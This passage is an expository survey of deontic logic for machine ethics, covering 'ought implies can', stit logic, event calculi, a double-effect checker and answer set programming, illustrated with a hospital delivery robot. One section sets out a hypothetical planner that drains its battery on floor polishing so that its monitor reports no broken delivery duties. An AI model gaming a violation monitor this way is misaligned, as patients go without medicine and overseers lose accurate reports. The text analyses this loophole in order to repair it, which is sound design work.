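The weakest version of "ought implies can" is ¬O(⊥), where ⊥ stands for any contradiction. It is a theorem of SDL because a contradiction implies everything, so O(⊥) would give both O(p) and O(¬p) by the inheritance rule, which axiom D excludes. ¬O(⊥) also implies axiom D, because SDL combines O(p) and O(¬p) into O(p ∧ ¬p). In a logic that does not combine duties, ¬O(⊥) can hold without axiom D, since someone could have a duty to do each of two incompatible acts without having a duty to do both together.

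The second version is O(p) → ◇p, where ◇p means "p can still come about". SDL has no such operator, and adding one does not by itself guarantee the principle. For example, after somebody has sealed the postbox, the robot might still mail the letter in every ideal world, even though none of those worlds can now come about. O(mail) is then true and ◇mail is false. To guarantee the principle, a designer must also require that at least one ideal world can still come about.

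The third version is O(R, p) → ◇Does(R, p), which means that if R ought to see to p, then R has a choice that guarantees p. SDL does not represent agents, so it cannot express this version. Horty's stit logic does not need it as an axiom, because every undominated action guarantees whatever R ought to see to. R therefore has the required choice as long as some action is undominated.

Van Berkel and Lyon (2026) catalogue ten versions of "ought implies can" in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*. They start from a stit logic with very few assumptions, in which O(R, p) means only that it ought to be the case, for R, that p. They then work out what each version requires of the ideal worlds.

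| Ought implies | What follows from O(R, p) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬O(R, ¬p) | Some world is ideal |
| Actual possibility | ◇p | Some world is ideal, and all ideal worlds are open |
| Ability | ◇Does(R, p) | All ideal worlds are open, and one of R's choices contains only ideal worlds |
| Violability* | ◇¬p | None |
| Refrainability* | ◇Does(R, ¬Does(R, p)) | None |
| Opportunity* | ◇p ∧ ◇¬p | As for actual possibility |
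| Ability and opportunity* | ◇Does(R, p) ∧ ◇¬p | As for ability |
| Control* | ◇Does(R, p) ∧ ◇Does(R, ¬p) | As for ability |
| That p ought to be possible | O(R, ◇p) | None |
| That R ought to be able | O(R, ◇Does(R, p)) | Every choice with an ideal world contains only ideal worlds |

Anyone who accepts the ability version must also accept the versions that require logical and actual possibility. Horty's logic meets every requirement in the table. The requirement in the next-to-last row needs no extra assumption, because it follows from the inheritance rule and the principle that whatever is the case is possible.

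The starred rows prove less than they seem to, because they concern only duties that someone can violate, and van Berkel and Lyon build violability into the definition of such a duty. They admit that this may look ad hoc, but without it violability would contradict the necessitation rule, which makes tautologies obligatory. The formulas for violability and refrainability are equivalent in their semantics, although they present refrainability as stronger, on the grounds that a gust of wind may close a window that R ought to open. If the wind can close the window after R's choice, that choice does not guarantee an open window, and the formula for refraining requires nothing more.

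### Guidance and fairness

One argument for the principle is that an ought should help somebody decide what to do. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) quotes R. M. Hare's example of a sailor whom a gale is driving onto the French coast. "Shall I land in France?" is no longer a practical question for him, so neither is "ought I to?". A second argument appeals to fairness. In David Copp's example, sharks would stop Aurelia from reaching a drowning man, which seems enough to show that she is not morally required to rescue him.

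The fullest defence is by Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, who derives the principle from three premises:

1. If an agent has an obligation to do something, the agent has a reason to do it.
2. If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is a potential action of the agent.
3. If doing something is a potential action of an agent, the agent can do it.

"Can" here means having both the ability (skills, physical capacities and knowledge) and the opportunity. The third premise is true by definition, and Vranas expects most resistance to the second. The second premise is convincing when applied to reasons that help someone decide what to do, but an opponent can say that a promise remains a reason even when nobody can act on it.

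The ability in this argument is also weaker than the one in stit logic. Vranas counts a chess player as able to beat an opponent who usually wins, whereas Does(R, p) requires a choice that guarantees p. Van Berkel and Lyon suggest that he holds something like their "ability and opportunity" version, but this difference makes that doubtful. Under the stit version, a hospital robot whose only route to a ward is an unreliable lift has no duty to see to it that the medicine arrives, though it may have a duty to take the lift.

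Even a good argument from fairness may not justify an axiom. *Demanding the Impossible* (Kühler 2015) asks whether a demand for the impossible is a conceptual mistake or merely unfair. If it is merely unfair, such demands exist and people should withdraw them, but a logic that makes them contradictory cannot describe the unfairness.

### Promises that nobody can keep any more

The best-known objection concerns people who make themselves unable to do their duty. In Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example, Adam promises to meet Brown at six but goes at five to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. If Adam phones from the cinema at six, Brown may naturally reply that Adam ought to be at the meeting place now. Michael Stocker wrote that it would be "at best a bad joke" for people who have squandered their money to say that they no longer ought to repay their debts.

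Vranas replies that the original duty ends when the inability begins, and that new duties usually replace it. In his example, you promised to return a friend's rare book by nine but left it in a distant country. At half past eight, you can buy the only other copy. You clearly ought to buy it and give it to your friend, but you clearly have no duty to hand over both copies, so he infers that the first duty has already ended.

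This is less decisive than it looks, because the duty to buy the second copy could be a contrary-to-duty obligation, which leaves the first duty in force without creating a duty to hand over both books.

Vranas's account of blame is stronger. A man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine boards a plane to Seattle at half past eight. Vranas holds that he is to blame for boarding, because he still had a duty then not to do anything that would make him miss the wedding. If she phones just after he boards and calls the wedding off, he is no longer to blame for missing it, but he is still to blame for boarding. He can therefore remain blameworthy after his duty to attend has ended.

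Ordinary usage gives the critics some support. In *How “Ought” Exceeds but Implies “Can”*, Turri gave 120 people a story in which Alex has promised to deliver a package by four, and his sister Julia says he ought to do so. Participants rated two statements on a seven-point scale.

| Version of the story | Julia describes a moral obligation | Julia encourages Alex to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Ability not mentioned | 4.8 | 6.4 |
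| Delivery just barely possible | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Delivery no longer possible | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Turri concludes that "ought" both describes responsibilities and encourages people to meet them, and that only the encouragement depends on ability. But 4.3 is still above the midpoint, so some participants apparently heard encouragement to do what Julia had just called impossible. This suggests they read the statements loosely. Vranas adds that the woman in Boston might well say "you ought to be here" at one minute past nine, when everybody agrees the duty to arrive by nine is over.

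Sinnott-Armstrong explains "can" as something people suggest when they give advice, namely that it is possible to follow it, and not as part of the meaning of "ought". *‘Ought Implies Can’* replies that "can" fails the usual tests for what a speaker merely suggests. If Sinnott-Armstrong is right, the principle belongs in the software that gives advice and not among the logic's axioms.

### A robot with an empty battery

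Suppose a delivery robot promises at nine to bring one dose to the east ward and one to the west ward by noon. Each trip uses 40% of a full battery, and the charger is out of order until one. At ten the robot has 90% of its charge. It then polishes the corridor floors, although nobody asked it to. Let e and w stand for the two deliveries, and add to standard deontic logic (SDL) the axiom O(p) → ◇p (if p is obligatory, then p is possible).

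| Time | Charge | What the robot can do | Duties with the axiom | Duties without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 90% | Both deliveries | e and w | e and w |
| 11:00 | 50% | Either, but not both | At most one | e and w |
| 11:30 | 20% | Neither | None | e and w |
| Noon | 20% | Neither | None | e and w, both broken |

At eleven, the robot can still make either delivery, but not both. SDL would combine O(e) and O(w) into O(e ∧ w), which the axiom rules out, so at least one of the two obligations must be false, and the axiom does not determine which. At half past eleven, ◇e and ◇w are both false, so O(e) and O(w) are false too.

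Suppose a monitor reports a violation when a duty still in force at its deadline is unfulfilled. Under the axiom, a robot with an empty battery at noon has no duty to deliver, so the monitor reports nothing. A rule requiring the robot to notify a ward after breaking a duty to deliver does not apply either. A planner that minimises reported violations would therefore rate an empty battery as highly as two completed deliveries, and if it earned a single point for clean floors, it would polish the floors instead of delivering. An engineer can create the same loophole without the axiom by writing the duty as "deliver if the battery allows it".

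Dropping the axiom makes the record accurate but complicates the robot's next decision. At half past eleven, the robot has two duties that it cannot fulfil. A checker that requires every duty to be fulfilled will reject every action, including a call to warn the wards.

### Three repairs

The first repair gives each duty two times, one for when the agent has it and one for when the agent must act. Vranas states his principle this way, so an agent who can't keep an appointment in the afternoon may still have had a duty in the morning to keep it. The monitor can then store "at ten, the robot had a duty to deliver by noon" and record whether the robot fulfilled the duty, the ward released the robot from it, or it became impossible. This keeps the history, but it doesn't distinguish the robot that polished floors from one whose battery failed. Both may owe the wards an explanation, since Vranas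 allows compensatory duties to follow from a duty that ended unfulfilled, even if no one broke it.

A second repair separates the two cases by adding a duty to stay able to comply. Let c be "the robot spends no more than 10% of its charge on other things before noon". SDL can derive this duty at ten, provided that the ideal worlds are all still open:

1. O(e ∧ w) holds, because the robot has promised both deliveries.
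2. In every open world where it makes both, c is true, so O((e ∧ w) → c) holds.
3. O(c) follows by axiom K.

At ten the robot can still save its charge, so the axiom does not remove O(c). The robot breaks this duty once polishing has used more than 10% of the battery, whereas a robot whose battery fails does not break it. But the monitor has to compare the duty just before each choice with the result, because after the polishing c is impossible and O(c) disappears too.

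Duties to maintain a condition are harder to program than duties to act. Hatschka and colleagues admit that such duties are cumbersome in their method. For example, keeping a child dry may require keeping the child indoors before it rains. A robot with a duty to keep its battery charged would similarly have to predict how much charge every detour would use. If the duty had no exceptions, it would also prevent the robot from using its battery to help a patient who has fallen.

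The third repair keeps blame in a record of its own. Bradley argues that "ought" has different meanings in different conversations. When people express an ideal, it does not imply "can". When they deliberate or give advice, it does. When they assign blame, it does unless the agent is to blame for the inability. At noon, a system could therefore store three separate claims about the east ward:

- The dose ought to be on the ward. This is true whatever the robot can do.
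- The robot ought to call the ward. This can guide its next action.
- The robot ought to have delivered the dose. This is true if it drained its battery on the floors and false if the battery failed.

The third claim needs an independent account of who caused the inability, and the duty to save charge can provide one. Many people would blame whoever wrote the robot's scheduler, so the record should include the cause as well as the robot's name.

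In *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, Vranas (2024) keeps the principle for agents but allows that a state of affairs may be obligatory even when no one can bring it about. Suppose a company must file its tax return by five, and its network crashes at 4:55. The accountant no longer has a duty to get the return filed, but it may still be obligatory *that* the return be filed, because the regulation remains in force. SDL's O operator, which doesn't refer to an agent, suits such requirements as long as the designer doesn't add O(p) → ◇p.

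### What "can" means in a planner

Whichever repair an engineer chooses, the program still needs a test for ◇. At half past eleven, four plausible tests disagree about the east ward:

| Test | Can the robot deliver? |
|---|---|
| The delivery involves no contradiction | Yes |
| The laws of physics allow it | Yes, for example with a battery from another robot |
| The planner finds a plan | Only if its list of actions includes a way to get power or help |
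| The robot's present resources are enough | No |

The logical test almost never releases the robot from a duty, but the planner's test can release it too easily. A search may fail because no plan exists, because it ran out of time, or because a programmer left "ask a porter" off the list of actions. Under the axiom, each of these failures cancels the duty, so deleting an action from the software can cancel a duty that people outside the hospital's IT department think the robot still has. The planner's test can also keep a duty that the robot cannot fulfil, for example if a faulty gauge shows 60% and the planner schedules a trip that the battery cannot support.

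The test of present resources leaves out what the robot could do later. Kühler discusses Michael Zimmerman's idea that people can "remotely" do things they cannot do immediately, such as drive a car that is in the garage until noon. If the dose were due at five, the robot could wait for the charger and then deliver it, so its empty battery at half past eleven would not end the duty.

What an agent can do can also depend on what it knows. Suppose the ward door has a keypad and the robot does not know the code. Some sequence of key presses would open the door, so in ordinary stit logic the robot has a way to open it. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca's *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* instead connects "can" with what an agent can *knowingly* do. On that reading, the robot cannot open the door, although it may be able to ask for the code.

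Finally, the test for what a robot can do must leave out the robot's own decision. A deterministic program in a given state, with given inputs, will do only one thing. If the test included the program, its state and its inputs, ◇p would imply p for every act p of the robot. Together with O(p) → ◇p, this gives O(p) → p, so no robot could break a duty.

The logic program of Hatschka and colleagues has this feature by design. One of its rules rejects any solution in which an act is both obligatory and not possible, and "not possible" covers acts that the agent has merely chosen not to do. The agent therefore performs every act that is obligatory in a solution. In their example, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take a child to hospital. The solution contains a duty to help the child but no duty to meet the friend. The solver still penalizes the missing duty, so it can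 choose well between actions, but the list of duties alone does not show that a promise was broken.

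## Events, beliefs and intentions: deontic event calculi

To find out why a dose never reached the ward, an investigator has to know what happened and when, what the robot knew at the time, and what it was trying to do. The event calculus represents what happened and when. The deontic cognitive event calculus adds operators for knowledge, intention and obligation.

### Events and what they change

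Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986 as a logic program. It describes the world by *fluents*, which are conditions that can hold at some times and not at others, such as "the robot is carrying the dose". Four predicates do most of the work:

- happens(e, t): event e happens at time t.
- initiates(e, f): event e makes fluent f begin to hold.
- terminates(e, f): event e makes fluent f stop holding.
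- holds(f, t): fluent f holds at time t.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, use whole numbers for times. A fluent holds at t + 1 if an event at t initiates it, or if it held at t and no event at t terminated it. Otherwise it does not hold.

Suppose the lift works at the start, and the robot collects a dose at time 1 and hands it to a nurse on the ward at time 3. Collecting the dose initiates "carrying", and handing it over terminates "carrying" and initiates "on the ward".

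| Time | Event | Carrying | On the ward | Lift works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no | no | yes |
| 1 | robot collects the dose | no | no | yes |
| 2 | none | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | robot hands over the dose | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | none | no | yes | yes |

The robot is still carrying the dose at time 3 because it had the dose at time 2 and nothing happened then to change that. The last column stays the same throughout, even without a formula to specify that collecting a dose leaves the lift in working order.

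This is how the event calculus addresses the frame problem, which is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. In ordinary first-order logic, a designer would need a separate axiom for nearly every pair of an event and a fluent, so 100 kinds of event and 1,000 fluents could require almost 100,000 axioms. The event calculus needs one rule, which relies on default negation: the program assumes that nothing terminated a fluent unless it can prove that something did. If a visitor takes the dose from the tray and no sensor records it, the program will still conclude that the robot has the dose.

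A simpler approach, assuming as few changes as possible, can allow changes that no event causes. In a well-known example, somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots Fred. Either Fred dies, or the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and he survives. The second outcome involves no more changes than the first, but the event calculus rules it out because no event unloads the gun.

In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) extend a standard solution of the frame problem to duties, so that duties also persist. They mainly have legal contracts in mind. In their example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires a duty to get it locked, and the duty carries over from each situation to the next until something explicitly ends it. They define an obligation as whatever is true in all accessible situations, much as SDL does with ideal worlds, so their account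 also has the inheritance rule and Ross's paradox.

Someone therefore has to list which events end a duty, and that list has moral content. A designer who lists "the battery runs out" alongside "the robot delivers the dose" has adopted Vranas's view that inability ends a duty.

### Adding beliefs, intentions and oughts

The deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC, comes from the laboratory of Selmer Bringsjord, who also worked on the 2006 hospital robots. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describe it as a logic with the event calculus at its core and a set of operators on top, each indexed to an agent and a time:

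- K(a, t, φ): agent a knows at time t that φ. B(a, t, φ), for belief, and I(a, t, φ), for intention, work in the same way.
- O(a, t, φ, χ): at time t, given φ, agent a ought to see to it that χ. Officially, χ has to say that somebody performs, or does not perform, some action.

Further operators cover desire, perception, communication and common knowledge.

Treating "knows" as an ordinary predicate in first-order logic leads to contradictions. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe is the owner of the knife. First-order logic allows "Moe" to replace "the owner of the knife", so it follows that the detective both knows and does not know that Moe is the killer. One way to avoid this is to encode all the rules of proof as first-order formulas, as Bringsjord's group did in 2006, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call that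 approach "excruciatingly slow". Their program, ShadowProver, alternates between a fast first-order prover and special rules for operators such as "knows". Before calling the first-order prover, it replaces each formula that begins with an operator by a blank symbol, its "shadow", so that the prover cannot substitute anything inside the formula.

Some of the rules are familiar from other logics of knowledge. An agent knows what it perceives and believes what it knows, and whatever it knows is true. It also believes everything it could prove from its beliefs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend this rule as an idealisation that suits organisations and strategic agents better than people. When one agent tells another that φ, the hearer believes that the speaker believes φ.

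Only one rule in the list mentions O. If an agent believes φ, believes that it ought to see to χ given φ, and really ought to, then it knows that it intends χ. Here is how a robot that finds a runaway trolley heading for two people comes to have an intention:

1. The robot knows that it is in the trolley situation, and so believes it.
2. The robot believes that, in this situation, it ought to keep the two people alive.
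3. It is true that the robot ought to do so.
4. By the rule for O, the robot knows that it intends to keep them alive.
5. What the robot knows is true, so it does intend this.

Another rule leads from intending an act to perceiving that the act happens. According to *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018), which uses the same calculus, this ignores agents that fail to carry out their intentions. The calculus also holds that an agent knows whatever it perceives, and that whatever it knows is true. So if an agent ought to perform an act, and recognises both the duty and the situation, the rules imply that it performs the act. The designers of the 2006 robots assumed that the robots would fulfil their stringent obligations, and DCEC builds that assumption into the logic itself.

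Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their two-place O blocks the standard contradictions of SDL "and beyond". It blocks many of them because DCEC has so few rules for O. DCEC has no axiom D, and an agent with a duty to act and a duty not to act intends both. It also has no inheritance rule, so Ross's paradox does not arise. But Chisholm's story still leads to a contradiction if Jones knows that he ought to go to his neighbours, because the rules then imply that he goes, and one of the story's premises is that he does not.

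### Double effect, clause by clause

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas, sometimes permits an act with both good and bad effects if the harm is a side effect, but not if it is a means to the good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose it partly because people's choices in trolley experiments tend to fit it, whatever their background. They also cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged a robot differently from a human in the same kind of dilemma. That result weakens the case for giving a robot the rule that people apply to each other.

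In their version an act complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- F1: The act is not forbidden. The prover checks this by failing to prove a prohibition.
- F2: The good effects outweigh the bad by more than a threshold γ. Each fluent has a numerical utility at each moment, and the sum runs up to a time limit H.
- F3a: The agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 would still hold without the other good effects.
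- F3b: The agent does not intend any bad effect. As with F1, the prover has to fail to prove that it does.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good one.
- F5: If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have had to act.

They left F5 for later, because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

F4 needs a definition of "means". The program removes from its description of the case every formula that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means to it. For example, a stone flies at a window and the window breaks. Without the stone the window stays whole, so the flying stone was a means to the breakage. (Two of the printed formulas contain slips. F1 has an extra "not", which would reject acts that the prover can show to be permitted, and the definition of "means" keeps the formulas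 that it should remove. The reported verdicts fit the intended versions.)

The tests use two cases from a set of 19 trolley problems. In both, a trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the robot can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the robot can push one person in front of the trolley, which kills him and stops the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1, and γ is 0.5.

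| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the case | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | complies | violates F4 |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases took another 0.57 seconds. In the first case, the switch would still save the two people if the one person weren't there. In the second, nothing would stop the trolley without him, so his death counts as a means.

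The two cases differ only in F4, so the push passes F3b, meaning that the program finds no intention to kill. This is to be expected, because the robot's intentions come from its duties, and the designers gave it a duty to save the two people. DCEC has no rule that an agent who intends an end also intends the means it has chosen. This matters for Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, a more permissive principle that allows harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their formalisation covers this doctrine too, but removing F4 while keeping these intentions would permit the robot to push the man.

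The definition of "means" also tests for the wrong thing, namely whether the good effect depends on the *person or object* involved in the bad effect. Suppose a drug causes nausea and later cures the patient's infection. If the program removes every formula that mentions the patient, it can no longer derive that the patient is cured, so the nausea counts as a means to the cure and the robot may not give the drug. The verdict can change if the designer describes the good effect as the end of the fluent "infected" instead of the start of the fluent "cured", because a patient who is missing from the description is not infected either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is "far from perfect" and that it becomes less intuitive when two effects share an object. For planning programs they sketch a better one, under which an effect is a means if an earlier step of the plan requires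 it as a precondition. The nausea would then not count as a means, because no step of the treatment requires it.

F2 has a different problem. It adds up the utilities of the fluents that an act starts and subtracts those of the fluents that it ends. Switching the trolley starts one death and ends none, because the two people on the main track are not dead yet. If the formula is read literally, the sum is negative and switching the trolley fails the condition. Comparing simulations with and without the act gives the sensible answer, one death instead of two, but then the program needs some way to credit an act with what it prevents.

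### Causing and preventing

Berreby and colleagues had given prevention its own definition two years earlier. They were reacting to a logic program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya in which the programmer labels each killing in advance as intentional or not. They objected that the programmer, not the program, then makes the moral judgement. They wanted their own program, written in answer set programming, to start from an ethics-free description of the world, work out what causes what, and only then apply an ethical rule.

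Their causal model follows chains of events and fluents. A fluent is a consequence of the event that initiates it, and an event is a consequence of the fluents it needs to happen. This lets the model identify causes that fail the simple test of whether the effect would have happened without them. For example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands by with a second rock in case she doesn't throw. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but the model still counts her throw as a cause because the chain of events leads back to it.

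One event prevents another if it ends a fluent on the chain leading to the second event, the second event's other conditions are met, and the second event does not happen. With this definition, Berreby and colleagues can state the ban on harmful means without mentioning intentions, since they treat using a harm as a means as equivalent to intending it. One of their four rules forbids any act that causes something bad that prevents something else bad. Pushing the onlooker causes a fatal crash, and that crash prevents the crash with five workmen, so the push is impermissible. Throwing the switch directly prevents the crash with the workmen. The solver returns a single answer set, in which the agent throws the switch.

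In the printed run, the switch moves the train to the side track at time 0, but the train also rolls forward along the main track, so at time 1 it is in both places. The workmen survive because the program allows only one automatic event at a time and gives precedence to the move along the side track. The program reaches the expected verdict even though its ethics-free description of the train's movement is wrong. The program also requires the agent either to push or to switch, so if a designer reverses the numbers of people on the two tracks, both acts are impermissible and the program has no answer set.

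*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) objects that this event calculus cannot express counterfactuals and so cannot deal adequately with the causal side of responsibility. The objection is strongest for omissions. A robot that stands by while a patient chokes performs no action whose consequences the model could record. To blame the robot, one has to ask what would have happened if it had called for help. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) continues work on the causal part with a sound and complete implementation in answer set programming.

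### Swapping one ethical theory for another

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) divides the program into four models. An action model simulates events, and a causal model traces which events caused which. A model of the Good then scores the events, and a model of the Right uses the results to determine which acts are permissible. A designer can replace any of the ethical parts without changing the rest.

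Their example is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. The figures are for 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma cures 50 patients and kills 30, and 30 of those cured survive only because they receive organs from those killed. Berreby and colleagues ran eight tests of rightness with two theories of the Good. Under the first, curing people is good because it is helpful, and killing them is bad. Under the second, an event is bad if it violates the right to life, and any other event that involves people is good.

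| Test | Permitted, if the Good is helpfulness | Permitted, if the Good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | all three | all three |
| Least bad worst outcome | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits outweigh costs | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all three | all three |
| Ban on killing | none | none |
| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | none | none |
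| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Switching between the two theories of the Good reverses the verdict of act utilitarianism. With helpfulness, Gamma scores 50 − 30 = 20 and comes first. With the right to life, each unchanged patient counts as a right respected, so Alpha scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, against 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. By the same arithmetic, a pill that affected nobody would score 100 and beat all three. The flaw is easy to find because the theory of the Good is written separately, in a few lines, and this is the best argument for the modular design.

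The Kantian test is stricter than Kant's own ethics. It forbids any act that affects someone in a way that was not its aim, and leaving a patient unchanged counts as affecting them. A treatment that cured 99 people and did nothing for one would fail the test.

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) criticises a framework of this kind for judging acts by one principle at a time, when moral decisions often involve several duties at once. The table illustrates this problem, since a doctor who consults all eight tests gets eight lists that the program has no rule for combining.

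### Who supplies the intentions?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object to logic programs such as Berreby's for a different reason. These programs have no operators for belief or intention, and adding such attitudes as ordinary predicates leads to errors like the one about Moe. They also think that intentions can make a moral difference when everything else is equal. Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. Only the first complies with the doctrine if the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so.

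A car's intentions cannot always be inferred from its utilities. Winning a million dollars, for example, has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it. A checker for the doctrine of double effect therefore needs direct access to the system's intentions and prohibitions. In a planning program, the explicit goal can serve as the intention. A complete black box is impossible to verify, because a checker that asked it for its intentions would have to assume that its answers were true.

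Other people's intentions are even harder to determine. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes software that locks a gun when its user is about to commit murder. ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the software must lock an attacker's gun, and three seconds to prove that it must not lock a gun the police need to stop him. In a simulation, the designers can specify what the person holding the gun intends, but in actual use the software would have to find this out.

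The 2017 version could not represent uncertainty. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, use beliefs of different strengths. In their example, whether soldiers may blow up a building depends on whether the people inside are planning an attack and whether any of them is a civilian. One drone detects nobody, a second has a software fault and reports a contradiction, and a radar operator sees two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After a repair, the second drone reports that the two people are civilians with a car engine. An adjudicating program weighs the reports and concludes that the double-effect conditions are not met. Reasoning about each report took between 2.9 and 3.8 seconds. Bringsjord and colleagues implemented only part of the reasoning and assumed that the machines could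 already turn their observations into formulas.

They respond to the complaint that people must write such knowledge by hand with a plan to connect the system to existing databases of facts, and they add that automated reasoning might itself generate new knowledge. This may supply facts about buildings, but it is less clear how it would supply the duty to save two people on a track. The designers of the trolley test also wrote that duty in by hand, though they would have preferred the robot to derive it from more basic premises. RAIR Lab's *Publication List*, which runs to 2022, shows that the group moved on to ethical planning under uncertainty and to explaining modal proofs in natural language.

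Fluents are still either true or false, even when beliefs come in degrees. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) counts the event calculus among the established approaches to machine ethics. It argues that two-valued logic is too coarse for ethically sensitive situations and proposes graded values instead.

### Proof rules without possible worlds

As with LogiKEy's higher-order logic, no program can settle every question in DCEC. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord answer that people who verify software face the same obstacle and routinely overcome it, and they suggest building a library of common proof patterns. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) add that logics for ethics need their own methods of automation, because their requirements differ from those of other logics, such as logics of time.

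A bigger problem than speed is that F1 and F3b require that *no* proof exists of a prohibition or of a bad intention. A prover can confirm that a proof exists by finding it, but in general it can't confirm by searching that none exists. In practice, the prover stops at a time limit. If the software then treats the missing proof as a pass, it will permit more actions on a slow computer than on a fast one. It would be safer to treat an unfinished search as a reason to wait for a human, as the 2006 method did.

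The calculus also differs from SDL in how its operators get their meaning. Bringsjord and colleagues reject possible worlds and hold that an operator's meaning comes entirely from the rules of proof. They find this closer to the traditional idea of knowledge as justified belief than defining knowledge as what is true in all worlds compatible with what somebody knows. For obligation, this approach avoids having to say which worlds are ideal or how to rank them. But a designer loses some useful checks, such as a test of soundness, the property that a logic proves only what is true. That test compares proofs with a separate account of truth, and Bringsjord and colleagues say that asking about soundness makes no sense for their calculi. They mention a replacement semantics based on hypergraphs, a kind of network, but do not develop it there.

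Inference rules alone do not guarantee that a connective has a sensible meaning, as Arthur Prior showed with one he invented, "tonk". Its rules let us infer "p tonk q" from p, and q from "p tonk q", so any statement follows from any other. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow new operators as long as they have "appropriate" rules. Somebody therefore has to judge which rules are appropriate, and for "ought" this is partly a judgement about ethics.

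The rules for O are thin, though not absurd like those for "tonk". *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* gives an older version of the calculus with two rules for O, one of which lets equivalent conditions replace each other. The later lists keep only the other, which leads from an ought to an intention. No rule for O leads *to* an ought, so every duty has to come from the code that people write. The remaining rule would also be just as plausible for orders, since an obedient robot intends to do what it recognises that its manager has ordered, whether or not the order is decent. Bringsjord and colleagues can reply that the ethical theory, which users add as further axioms, makes an ought moral. That is a reasonable division of labour, but then "ought" would not mean quite the same thing in two hospitals with different codes.

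## Treating the unproved as false: ethics in logic programs

The double-effect checker and the event calculus both treat some statements as false because they cannot prove them, as logic programs normally do. This keeps the programs short, but it also means that anything the programmer leaves out can change the verdict.

### Two kinds of "not"

The closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter named in 1978 in work on databases, is that whatever is not stated or derivable is false. For example, a traveller who finds no Tuesday flight to Lima in an airline's timetable can conclude that the airline has none, because the timetable lists all its flights. In the same year, Keith Clark explained how programs can apply this assumption through negation as failure. A program tries to prove p, and if every attempt fails, it accepts "not p". Clark justified this by reading the program's rules for p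 as a complete list of the ways p can be true.

Answer set programming (ASP) has both default negation, `not p`, which holds when nothing establishes that p is true, and strong negation, `-p`, which holds only if a fact or rule establishes that p is false. *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a railway crossing. A rule with `not train` lets people cross when they have no information about a train. A rule with `-train` lets them cross only when they have evidence that no train is coming. Solvers usually treat `-train` as a new symbol and reject any answer set that contains both `train` and `-train`, so somebody has to write a fact or rule that makes `-train` true.

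A program for a medication robot shows how a solver finds an answer set. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and".

1. `due.` A dose is due.
2. `give :- due, not allergy.` The robot gives the dose if it is due and there is no proof of an allergy.
3. `hold :- due, not give.` The robot holds the dose back if it is due and there is no proof that the robot gives it.

To test a candidate set of conclusions, we first delete every rule containing "not x" for some x in the set. We then delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules and work out what follows from those rules. The candidate is an answer set if the conclusions that follow are exactly its members.

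| Candidate | Rules left | What follows | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| due | due; give if due; hold if due | due, give, hold | no |
| due, hold | due; give if due; hold if due | due, give, hold | no |
| due, give, hold | due; give if due | due, give | no |
| due, give | due; give if due | due, give | yes |

The robot gives the dose. If a nurse adds the fact `allergy`, rule 2 no longer applies and the only answer set is {due, allergy, hold}. The new fact removes a conclusion, which a new premise can never do in SDL.

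Programmers can make a solver generate alternative actions with a pair of rules such as `a :- not b.` and `b :- not a.`, which has two answer sets, one with `a` and one with `b`. A rule with nothing before the `:-` is a constraint, which rules out every answer set that meets its condition. For example, `:- give, allergy.` rules out any answer set in which the robot gives the drug to an allergic patient.

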